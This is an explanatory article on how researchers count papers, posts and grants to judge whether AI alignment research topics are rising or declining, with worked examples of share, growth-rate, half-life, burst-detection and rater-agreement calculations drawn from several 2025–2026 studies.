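# Measuring the rise and decline of alignment research topics

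## What counts as an alignment topic, and what counts as its decline

AI alignment research is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. Researchers divide it into topics, which are lines of work with shared aims or methods, and often say that one topic is booming and another is dead. Several groups have tried to check such statements by counting papers, forum posts, grants and people. Their results depend on which work they count as alignment research and what they take "dead" to mean.

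### The field and its edges

More than a hundred people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. According to the agenda, alignment in principle concerns an AI system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists still know little about what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice most alignment research deals only with behaviour. "AI safety" is a wider term that also covers work such as assessing risks and monitoring systems after release. Many published counts are of safety papers as a whole, including those on alignment.

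The phrase "AI alignment" dates from about 2016, when a few researchers used it for the problem of keeping very capable future systems from acting against human interests. It is now used more widely and less precisely. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three current meanings: that a system reliably does the tasks people give it, that a system in use does not make undesirable social trends worse, and that a powerful system does not pursue its own goals and take over. Work that stops a chatbot from inventing facts is plainly alignment research in the first sense. A researcher worried about takeover might not count it, and might even object to it, because it makes the system more competent without making its aims safer.

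The number of papers that count as safety research depends heavily on the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a broad one in *How we define AI safety tools*, which covers research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few bad side effects. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro deliberately chose a narrow definition, limited to aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put the general reliability of ordinary models in a separate class. Of 1,882 papers that an earlier study by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had classed as safety, only 27% still counted as safety under the narrow definition, while 31% were classed as reliability and 32% as general machine learning.

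The work is also scattered. The field grew up mainly outside universities, and much of its early theory appeared on web forums. Today a result may appear in a machine learning conference paper, in a preprint on arXiv (a server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review), in a post on the discussion site LessWrong or its more specialised sister site, the Alignment Forum, or on an AI company's blog. Some results are never published. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third in a series of yearly surveys, covered papers and blog posts but mostly left out private documents and chat servers. In the first survey, from 2023, Gavin Leech and his co-author listed no public output that year for the theory team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, although the team was active. A study's corpus, the set of documents it counts, always leaves out some of these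 sources.

### The topics that recur

Authors also call a topic a direction, a track, an agenda or a subdomain. Eight of them come up again and again:

- Interpretability: working out what a trained model is computing by examining its internals, instead of judging it by its answers.
- RLHF and reward modelling: in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and the first model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.
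- Scalable oversight: finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can no longer check unaided, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides of a question.
- Red-teaming: attacking a model on purpose to see what bad behaviour comes out.
- Evaluations: testing whether a model has a given capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack, or a given tendency, such as deceiving its users.
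- AI control: designing procedures that get useful work out of a model safely even if the model is trying to subvert them.
- Value learning: getting an AI system to learn what people want from their behaviour or judgements, so that nobody has to write the goal down in full.
- Agent foundations: mathematical research on what an ideal agent is and how it reasons, independent of any particular AI system.

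Sources draw the borders between them differently. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, puts RLHF under value learning. Silva has no category called RLHF, only a broader one called "alignment training". Leech's 2023 review lists red-teaming under evaluations. Sources also use the same word differently. In the Singapore agenda, "control" means any monitoring of a finished system and any intervention in it, which is much broader than AI control in the sense above.

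The *Methodology* page of the 2025 review gives three possible grounds for treating a group of papers as one topic: similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The third matters when judging decline, because a topic that is mostly a circle of people around one researcher can drop off a list when that researcher changes jobs, even though others still use the methods.

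### Four meanings of decline

In the plainest sense, a topic has declined if fewer papers, posts or grants on it appear in a given period than before.

A topic may instead decline in share, which is its count divided by the count of everything in some chosen whole, such as all safety papers or all papers at a conference. In a fast-growing field, healthy topics often lose share. In Silva's data, from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, interpretability and closely related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. But the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, so the number on interpretability rose from about 19 to about 417. The same figures can therefore support a claim of steep decline or of twentyfold growth. Counts alone can also mislead, because the ten conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025.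 A topic could nearly triple its count without gaining share of all accepted papers, which is why Silva reports both measures.

Decline can also mean fewer people or less money, and neither necessarily changes along with the number of papers. A team that breaks up in spring may still have papers coming out the following winter, and a topic can grow on money that no funder reports. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a forum post built on a table of 323 events in the field's history, found only about $1 million in grants earmarked for interpretability, but yearly preprints matching its search terms for the topic rose from 69 to 657 between 2021 and 2025. Companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ interpretability researchers directly, and their salaries appear in no grant database, which probably explains much of the difference.

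Lower esteem is the hardest of the four to identify. Researchers may come to think a topic less promising, or less in need of new people, while papers on it keep appearing. In 2023 Leech guessed, with low confidence, that mechanistic interpretability (which tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations in detail) "probably has its share of people by now". By the genealogy's measure, preprints on interpretability then rose about fivefold in two years. This rise doesn't refute him, because he was judging where the next researcher would be most useful, which a count of papers doesn't measure.

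### What can become of a topic

When someone says that a topic has died, at least six different things may have happened to it.

- Abandoned: the people who worked on it stop, and nobody continues the work under any name.
- Absorbed: its methods become ordinary practice elsewhere, so that people no longer label them as alignment research. RLHF, now a standard step in building commercial chatbots, is the usual example.
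- Renamed: the work goes on under a new label, as much of reward modelling did under the label RLHF.
- Moved to another venue: researchers go on with the work but publish it somewhere else, say at conferences instead of on a forum, or keep it inside a company.
- Completed: researchers answer the question, or show that it has no answer, and turn to something else.
- Dormant: output stops for a time, but the question stays open and somebody may well take it up again.

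More than one of these can be true of the same topic, as RLHF and reward modelling show. Abandonment is the hardest of the six to establish, because it requires a search under every name the work might now have. The whole topic must also have been abandoned, not just one project. Leech's review calls an attempt by the nonprofit Redwood Research to train models out of harmful behaviour "defunct", but it lists the attempt under a broader category, adjusting models by correcting their outputs, and gives an estimate of about 1,000 people working in that category.

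Existing surveys use coarser categories. The genealogy sorts topics into rising, absorbed and faded, and its author warns that a topic that has gone quiet has usually been absorbed or slipped into the background. The 2025 review has one list for groups and topics with no public output that year but some other sign of activity, and another, headed "Graveyard", for those known to be inactive. In most cases its compilers wrote to the people concerned before deciding, which was sensible because a dormant topic and one that has gone private look the same from the outside. Neither source has a category for topics where the work was finished.

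### Why anyone keeps count

New researchers choose topics partly by which ones seem active. A stated aim of the 2025 review is to help them find their bearings, learn their options and see the standing criticisms of each. A student who hears that a topic is dead will probably not spend three years on it, and if that claim is wrong, the topic loses a researcher for no reason.

To tell which topics have too little support, funders also need to know where people and money are already going. The contributors to the Singapore agenda hope that it will inform research funding, but a list of priorities shows only which topics experts think deserve more work, not how much work is already being done on them.

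Another, historical question is what the field dropped and why. If nobody writes down that an approach failed, the next group may spend a year finding out again. Leech opened the 2023 review by complaining that researchers had no common knowledge of who was doing what, or of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed, what relates to what". His own entries show the problem. In the one on Ought, a nonprofit that had worked on breaking hard questions into easier ones, he could report only that "a pivot/spinoff of some sort happened", with the details unclear. In another, he reported that recursive reward modelling, a method in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, was "supposedly not dead".

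Researchers have since drawn on seven main kinds of evidence, each of which bears on some meanings of decline and not on others.

| Evidence | What it counts | Kind of decline it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | Papers accepted at chosen conferences, sorted by topic | Fewer outputs, smaller share |
| Preprints | Papers on arXiv that match a search phrase or resemble one another in wording | Fewer outputs, smaller share |
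| Citations and co-authorship | References to a topic's papers, and links between people who write together | Lower esteem (indirectly), fewer people |
| Forum posts and tags | Posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum that carry a topic label | Fewer outputs, smaller share |
| Grant records | Payments from funders to recipients | Less money |
| Landscape reviews | Projects, people and publications that compilers find by hand | Fewer people, fewer outputs |
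| Surveys and headcounts | Researchers' answers about their work and opinions, and estimates of staff numbers | Fewer people, lower esteem |

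## How a rise or fall is calculated

Whether a study counts papers, posts or grants, it produces one series of numbers for the topic and another for the whole corpus. The arithmetic for deciding whether the topic has risen or fallen is short but easy to get wrong.

### Count and share

A topic's share is n/N, where n is its count and N is the count of the whole. Between two years, the share is multiplied by the growth factor of n divided by the growth factor of N. The share therefore falls whenever the whole grows faster than the topic, even if the topic is growing quickly.

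At Silva's ten conferences, the number of interpretability papers grew 22-fold between 2020 and 2025, from 19 to about 417, while safety research grew 38-fold. Interpretability's share of safety research therefore fell to about 58% of its 2020 level (22/38 ≈ 0.58).

Although interpretability's share of safety research fell, its share of all papers accepted by the ten conferences rose nearly eightfold, from 0.27% in 2020 (those 19 papers) to 2.1% in 2025 (the 417). Shares must also add up to 100%, so growth in some topics lowers the share of others. In Silva's data, work on robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling went from 18% of safety papers to 60%, so other topics had to lose share even if nobody left them.

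### Growth per year

Many studies reduce a series to its compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that would turn the first count into the last:

growth rate = (last count / first count)^(1/years) − 1

For interpretability between 2020 and 2025 this gives 85% a year, and for safety papers as a whole 107%.

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used the same formula on 80,814 papers from five large AI conferences. The yearly total rose from 2,445 in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025, or 29.9% a year, so a topic had to grow at that rate to keep its share. They present reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good actions) as a case of strong, steady growth, from 138 papers to 1,202. But its share of all papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%, so nearly all of the increase came from the growth of the conferences themselves.

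The formula uses only the first and last years, so it misses any peak in between. For example, the number of papers on neural machine translation at ACL, the main conference on language processing, peaked at 64 in 2019, but a growth rate from 2017 to 2025 would not show that peak.

### Peak, slope and half-life

Dating a decline takes finer measures. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Espresso*, describe a platform that has followed AI papers since May 2023. It covers only the 2–3% of arXiv papers that users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, have picked out and voted on. By April 2026 there were 13,388 of them. A language model gives each paper about three topic labels, and a topic's share in a month is the number of papers with its label divided by all the labels given that month. From these monthly shares Du and colleagues calculate several figures:

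- Time to peak: the months from the topic's first appearance to its highest monthly share.
- Decline ratio: the average share over the latest three months, divided by the peak share.
- Slope: the steepness of the straight line that best fits the latest six months.
- Half-life: the months from the peak until the share is down to half of it.

An invented topic shows how they work.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
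|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 3% |

The peak is 8%, three months after the first appearance. The share averages 4% over the latest three months, so the decline ratio is 4/8, or 0.5. The share is back down to 4% in month 7, so the half-life is three months. The slope over months 3 to 8 is the sum of (t − t̄)(p − p̄) divided by the sum of (t − t̄)², where t is the month, p is the share, and t̄ and p̄ are their averages over those months. Here that is −9/17.5, a fall of about half a percentage point a month.

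Du and colleagues then sort topics into five phases, with names borrowed from the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle". A topic with a decline ratio below 0.65 and no real upward slope goes into the "trough of disillusionment". Large language models and diffusion models (the usual technique for generating images) are both in this phase, although the number of papers on each is still growing. Mechanistic interpretability is on the "plateau of productivity", which is the phase for topics that meet none of the other conditions, so the label doesn't show that the topic is mature.

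### Can a topic fade in a month?

The median topic in these data took 8 months to reach its peak and 1 month to fall to half that level. Du and colleagues conclude that topics "peak slowly but fade fast", and warn that yearly surveys may report a trend after it is over. It is hard to believe that research itself declines this fast, because projects take months, and people who took up a topic in spring will still be publishing on it in autumn even if they have lost interest.

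Chance could produce much of the result. The calculation includes any topic with at least 15 papers and four active months. If 15 papers are spread at random over the 35 months of data, with no trend, most months will have one paper or none, and the peak will be a month that happened to have two or three. The next month has about a 93% chance of having at most one paper, so a steady topic would nearly always seem to lose half its share in the month after its peak. Many of the topics are probably close to this size, because some 40,000 labels were spread over 6,673 topics, about six each.

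The decline ratio has a similar bias because it compares a three-month average with a single best month. If the invented topic's peak were also averaged over three months, its ratio would rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

The labels are another likely cause. The language model generates them freely, so "VLMs" and "Vision-Language Models" start out as two topics. A monthly step merges hundreds of labels into 15 to 20 groups, but the groups may differ from one month to the next, and a topic whose name changed would appear to have collapsed. The corpus also depends on votes, so a topic may fall because it got less attention that month, even if the amount of research on it didn't change.

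A few topics lasted longer, including instruction tuning (7 months) and 3D reconstruction (6 months). Du and colleagues attribute this to their practical value, but both also have settled names, which may have kept their labels consistent from month to month. For now, the one-month figure is better evidence about the monthly labels than about the research itself. To find out how much of it is real, someone would have to relabel every paper from one fixed list and smooth the shares before looking for a peak.

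### A fixed list of topics

Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, used the same list of topics throughout. They fitted a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021, and set the number of topics at 150. The model treats each paper as a mixture of topics, say 60% one and 40% another. Adding up these proportions for each year gives every topic's yearly share, with its definition unchanged over the 32 years. They then grouped the topics by how their shares changed over time and found 45 rising, 71 roughly stable and 34 declining.

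They also ran a regression for each topic on publication type rather than year, to test whether the topic is more common in journals or at conferences. Fuzzy logic and expert systems are more common in journals, and robotics and deep learning at conferences. This difference can distort a trend. Journal papers in the corpus increased 18-fold over the period and conference papers only 8-fold, so a topic more common in journals would have gained share overall even if its share within each type had stayed constant. A regression on both year and publication type would separate the two effects. But with 150 topics, the usual 5% threshold for significance would produce seven or eight false trends even if no topic was changing.

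A fixed list doesn't solve the problem of changing names either. The multilayer perceptron, an early kind of neural network that led the field in the early 1990s, is among the declining topics, while deep neural networks, which grew out of it, are among the rising ones.

### Bursts and sudden rises

The older standard for dating a rise is burst detection, which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg published in 2002 and which the mapping program CiteSpace applies to citations. In its simplest form, the method assumes that a topic is always in one of two states. In the normal state each paper belongs to the topic with probability p₀, usually the topic's average share over the whole period. In the burst state the probability is higher, say p₁ = 2p₀. For a year with n papers on the topic out of N, the burst state explains the count better by

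n ln(p₁/p₀) + (N − n) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Each switch into a burst carries a penalty, typically the logarithm of the number of periods. The method picks the sequence of states with the best total score after these penalties.

Suppose that a conference publishes 1,000 papers a year for six years, and that 5, 5, 20, 20, 5 and 5 of them are on the topic. Then p₀ is 1% and p₁ is 2%. Each 20-paper year scores 3.9 and the penalty for switching is ln 6, or 1.8, so the method finds a burst in years 3 and 4. With the same p₀, a single year with 15 papers would score only 0.4 and not qualify. The penalty stops the method from reacting to one odd month, which the half-life can't do. But the end of a burst only means that the topic has returned to its usual share of papers, not that it is dying.

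Khanbayov and Kurban tried to spot a surge before it happens. They flag a topic if it meets four conditions:

- It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

They fixed these thresholds on data up to 2021 and applied them to 223 topics as of 2022. Thirty of those topics at least tripled their 2022 count in some year up to 2025. The test had flagged 71 topics, including 19 of the 30, so 27% of its flags were right, against 13.5% for topics picked at random. Among others, it missed interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, because the term was too old to count as new. It would miss any dormant topic that revives for the same reason, and it has no counterpart for declines.

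Another flaw of the tripling rule is that it depends on the growth of the field, although Khanbayov and Kurban write that a relative threshold avoids this. The five conferences grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, so a topic that tripled over those years increased its share of papers by only about a third. Khanbayov and Kurban describe federated learning and causal inference as having plateaued after 2022, but each reached 2.5 times its 2022 count, so its share was larger at its peak than in 2022.

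### Small numbers

In a year with few papers, a share can swing widely although nobody has changed what they work on. With 34 safety papers in 2020, each one is worth three percentage points. The standard precaution, which Silva takes, is the Wilson interval: a range of underlying shares that fit the observed one. With p for the observed share n/N, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between

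(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N)

The interval is 39% to 71% for 19 papers out of 34, and 30% to 35% for 417 out of 1,282. These intervals don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for interpretability's fall in share. The size of the fall is much less certain, and combining the two intervals gives a range of about 7 to 39 percentage points. Silva marks any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable.

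The Wilson interval is most useful when a count is zero, which is when people are most tempted to call a topic dead. A simpler textbook formula then gives a range of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. Wilson's formula gives an upper limit of z²/(N + z²), so a topic's underlying share could still be as high as 10% if none of 34 papers is on it, or 0.18% if none of 2,182 is.

These intervals cover only the chance variation that comes from treating a year's papers as a sample of those that researchers might have published. They don't account for papers that the classifier put under the wrong topic, however many there are.

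### Incomplete years

A study published during a year or soon after it often lacks some of that year's papers. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted the topics of 104,482 papers into emerging, booming, mature and declining, partly by their growth from 2023 to 2025. Its 2025 data were incomplete and had 18,145 papers, compared with 20,944 for 2023 and 25,538 for 2024. A topic whose share of the papers stayed the same would therefore appear to shrink by 7% a year. The shortfall is far larger for some venues, such as systems and security conferences, which have 467 papers for 2023 and only 36 for 2025. A topic that appears only at those conferences would seem to shrink by 72% a year even if its share of their papers stayed the same.

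The first year can be incomplete too. For 2020, the same corpus has only 264 papers from five machine learning conferences, although one of them, NeurIPS, accepted 1,898 papers that year. Growth measured from 2020 would be much too high.

Missing papers distort shares less than counts, provided that they resemble the rest. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a forum post with yearly figures for three conferences, covers only two of them for 2026, because NeurIPS had not yet taken place. It lists 999 safety papers out of 11,979 for that year, against 744 out of 12,249 for 2025. The count has certainly risen, since NeurIPS can only add to it, but a fall could have been due to the missing conference. The rise in share, from 6.1% to 8.3%, is probably real too, because the three conferences have had similar shares.

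### A changing whole

Even with complete data, N may not cover the same kinds of papers in every year or study. NAACL, one of Silva's ten conferences, did not meet in 2020 or 2023, so N leaves out some language research in those years. For ACL in 2025, Silva counts 1,698 main-track papers, while Khanbayov and Kurban count 4,547, also described as main-track. The two studies have identical totals for NeurIPS and ICLR that year, so the larger ACL figure probably includes other tracks. A topic's share of ACL papers in 2025 could therefore be nearly three times as large in one study as in the other.

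A newer problem is that AI tools have made papers much easier to produce. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that these tools now let authors produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. STOC received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new limits. STOC's public list had 1,665 in November 2026, despite a cap of five per author. The committee also reports that submissions rose by 50% and 66% in a year at two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, and from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR.

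When total submissions double like this, neither count nor share is a good measure of interest in a topic. If a topic goes from 40 of 800 submissions to 60 of 1,665, its count rises by half and its share falls from 5% to 3.6%, though the number of researchers working on it may not have changed. The tools probably don't help every topic equally. A proof needs no laboratory or volunteers, so a mathematical topic such as agent foundations could rise in the counts without gaining any researchers. Counting distinct authors as well as papers would catch some of this. Accepted papers will increase less than submissions if conferences keep their programmes to a fixed size, but preprint servers have no such limit.

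The conferences' responses also affect the counts. ICLR now limits authors to 20 submissions each, and to one if they have never published at a major AI conference. STOC's *Call for Papers* for 2027 requires authors to post every submission on arXiv before the deadline. This will raise the preprint counts for late 2026 even if theorists did no more research than the year before, because some of these papers would once have appeared on arXiv months later or never.

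## Papers accepted at machine learning conferences

Conference proceedings are a convenient corpus because acceptance clearly determines which papers to include, the organisers publish the full list, and most of the conferences meet every year. In 2026, two studies used language models to sort whole proceedings by topic. The forum post, published in July, gives yearly figures for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and covers 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026. Silva's study, published in November, covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, including those three.

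| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | Share | Safety papers, ten conferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–22 | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |
| All years | 2,328 | 4.2% | 2,182 | 3.1% |

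In both studies, safety's share of accepted papers rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled. At the ten conferences, safety overtook AI ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213.

The two series match closely, but they are not independent. For 2020, 2022 and 2023, the studies have the same number of accepted papers at the three shared conferences. Both use DeepSeek models and sort papers into four classes with nearly the same names, and Silva's list of safety topics is the forum post's list plus two more. If DeepSeek's models tend to misread a certain kind of abstract, both studies probably contain the error.

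### From abstract to topic

Silva's procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the title and abstract of every main-track paper from the official proceedings. This gave 69,344 papers, of which 54 had no usable abstract.
2. Have a cheap model put each paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. The prompt tells the model to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because later steps can remove a paper but can't bring one back. This screen kept 3,172 papers as safety and 5,202 as ethics.
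3. Have a second version of the model reread each of these with a much longer prompt, and score how central the concern is to the paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for one of several equal goals, 3 for the main goal. Papers that score 1 drop out, which left 2,182 safety papers.
4. In the same reading, give each safety paper one main topic out of 19.
5. Repeat the work on a sample with a model from another company, and have a person judge the cases where the two models differ.

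A model can screen papers better than a keyword search can because the field's vocabulary is ambiguous. "Alignment" may refer to lining up two medical images, and "bias" is an ordinary statistical term. Running the long prompt on every paper without screening first would have cost about five times as much.

The forum post describes a similar procedure, in which one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigns the class and then one of 17 topics. The model also scores how central safety is to each safety paper on a seven-point scale. The post's website shows the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so anyone can check individual labels, but the post doesn't report how often a second model or a person would agree with them.

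The centrality score in step 3 has a large effect on how fast safety research seems to have grown. From 2020 to 2025, the final count of safety papers rose 38-fold, while the number that passed the screen rose only 10- to 12-fold, from about 140 to 170 papers to about 1,600 to 1,700. Silva reports that the screened share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final share in every year, and concludes that the growth doesn't come from a lenient screen. Both counts do show growth, but the gap affects its size because two points is four times the final share of 0.5% in 2020 and only a small fraction of the 6.4% in 2025.

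The second reading therefore removed at least three-quarters of the candidates from 2020 but only about a fifth of those from 2025. Early papers may really have mentioned safety mostly in passing, or a prompt written in 2026, in terms of highly capable systems and their misuse, may fit recent abstracts better than old ones.

### Which topics have the most papers

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
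|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
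| AI control | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | – | 91 |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | – | 13 |

Alignment training covers methods, including RLHF, that train a model to behave as intended. Safeguards are filters and other protections around a model. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result.

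Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers at the ten conferences and 60% at the three. Silva points out that control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together have 28 papers, or 1.3%, although people usually give these dangers as the reason for safety research.

The mix has also shifted away from interpretability. About six of Silva's safety papers in 2020 were on attacking, defending or testing models, or training them to behave, compared with about 770 in 2025. Silva attributes the change to the spread of chat models. This is plausible, since a jailbreak, for instance, is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse, and few models before 2022 refused anything.

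### How reliable are the labels?

Silva's check used Gemma 4, a model from Google, on 400 papers for the screen and 454 for the second reading. Weighted to represent the whole corpus, the results were:

| Decision | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as safety or ethics, or drop | 98% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Which of the four classes | 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Which group of topics | 85% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
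| Central enough to stay in the study | 85% | 0.46 | 0.79 |

The last two rows have the same agreement but very different kappas. Two raters who label papers at random will still agree on some of them, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₐ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (Pₐ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no decision where one rater chooses yes for a share p₁ of the papers and the other for a share p₂, chance agreement is

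Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

On a widely used scale from the statisticians Landis and Koch, values of 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted these limits were arbitrary.

Two raters would seldom choose the same topic group by chance, because there are many groups and none is overwhelmingly common, so kappa stays close to the raw agreement. The centrality decision has only two outcomes, and Silva's model let 77% of papers through. Two raters who each said yes at random 77% of the time would agree on 65% of papers, so 85% agreement is much less impressive there.

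When one answer dominates even more, kappa can collapse. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three people classify 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. All three gave the same answer for 84% of the trials, but kappa was only 0.04, because nearly every trial used individuals. Gwet's AC1, which replaces kappa's estimate of chance agreement, was 0.88. For a yes-or-no decision it uses

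Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of p₁ and p₂. This can't exceed 0.5, and it shrinks when one answer dominates, whereas kappa's version grows. Zec and colleagues recommend using AC1 in every case. But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable and that Landis and Koch's labels don't suit AC1, so 0.79 shouldn't pass for "substantial".

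The low kappa for centrality is only partly due to the dominance of one answer, which is Silva's explanation. With 85% agreement, kappa would have been 0.58 if both models had kept 77% of papers. A kappa of 0.46 requires a Pₑ of about 0.72, which means that Gemma kept about 91%. The reported AC1 of 0.79 supports this estimate, which gives π = 0.84 and, for AC1, Pₑ = 0.27. Gemma was therefore more lenient, and would have kept about two-thirds of the papers that Silva's model removed. AC1 is high despite this disagreement because most papers were easy cases that both models kept.

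The human check favoured the stricter model. One of the study's two authors read the titles and abstracts of the disputed papers and agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 disagreements about centrality, but in only 12 of 30 about the screen. In the other 18, the model had kept a paper that the human would have dropped, as expected from its instructions. Nobody looked for papers that both models got wrong in the same way.

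The encouraging figure for topic trends is the kappa of 0.83, but it applies to groups of topics, not to the 19 individual topics. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness are in the same group, so the kappa is no evidence that the model can tell them apart. It also covers groups of ethics papers, and there is no separate figure for safety.

Mislabelling matters most for the smallest topics. If the model had mislabelled 1% of interpretability papers as AI control, it would have added about eight papers to AI control, four times the topic's actual count. A rise or fall in any topic near the bottom of the table could therefore be due to labelling errors. Reading the papers is a sensible way to check, and a dozen papers take only an afternoon.

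### Why the studies disagree about early research

According to the forum post, the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, which means keeping a model's answers correct when someone tampers with its input, for instance by altering a few pixels in a photo. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's data, however, interpretability was already far ahead in 2020.

The main cause is probably Silva's rule for borderline cases. Silva counts adversarial robustness as safety only for language models and agents, and classifies the same work on narrow image models as reliability. Interpretability counts as safety even for toy models, if it gives general insight into how models work. The rule therefore excludes much of the early robustness work, which concerned image classifiers, but keeps early interpretability work. The forum post evidently included more of the robustness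 work.

Part of the difference comes from where the two studies draw the line between neighbouring topics. The post has more papers on adversarial robustness than Silva and fewer on red-teaming, but the two topics combined make up 25% of safety papers in each study. Similarly, the post has 55 papers under dangerous-capability evaluations and Silva only 11, but Silva has another 91 under evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, a category the post lacks.

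Neither ranking of the early topics is well supported. The post found 105 safety papers across all 17 topics from 2020 to 2022, so a different decision about a dozen image papers could have changed which topic came first.

### Wider definitions of safety

An older classification used a wider definition and a different method. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied how much safety and ethics researchers work together, so they first had to find both groups' papers. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms taken from survey articles. On a test set of hand-labelled papers, the safety terms caught 91% of safety papers but also produced false alarms 41% of the time. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide whether safety or ethics was each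 paper's main topic, which cut 11,831 papers to 6,442.

Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, with a reported Cohen's kappa of 0.925. This is probably their raw agreement rate, mislabeled, because they agreed on 111 of the 120 decisions, and 111/120 is exactly 0.925. The true kappa would be lower, by an amount that depends on how many of the papers were relevant.

Silva looked up these papers in the newer data and found 4,317 of them. Silva agreed with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics labels but only 27% of their safety labels. Roytburg and Miller's prompt defines safety as the technical problem of making advanced AI robust, reliable and well-behaved, which includes most of what Silva calls reliability. Other papers, such as those on "conservative" reinforcement learning, use safety terms in a different sense, and Silva puts these under general machine learning. The comparison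 uses the classes from the first screen, so the overlap would be even smaller after the centrality test.

Conversely, only about 680 of the 3,172 papers that Silva's screen classed as safety are among the 4,317. Roytburg and Miller didn't have the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, and Silva couldn't match a fifth of their papers, but these gaps seem too small to explain the whole difference. Roytburg and Miller's search terms may also have missed papers that use newer vocabulary. A study with a wide definition can therefore miss much of what a narrower one includes if it finds its candidates by keyword.

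In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) identified safety papers by keywords alone. They searched titles and abstracts from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language conferences for words such as "safe", "harm", "threat", "risk" and "jailbreak", and for terms covering fairness, toxicity, misinformation and other specific harms. They made some terms more precise after looking at the results, but had too many papers to check each match. By this measure, safety papers rose from about 600 (9% of papers) in 2022 to more than 2,000 (12%) in 2025. The forum post's count for 2022 was 48, at three of the same conferences.

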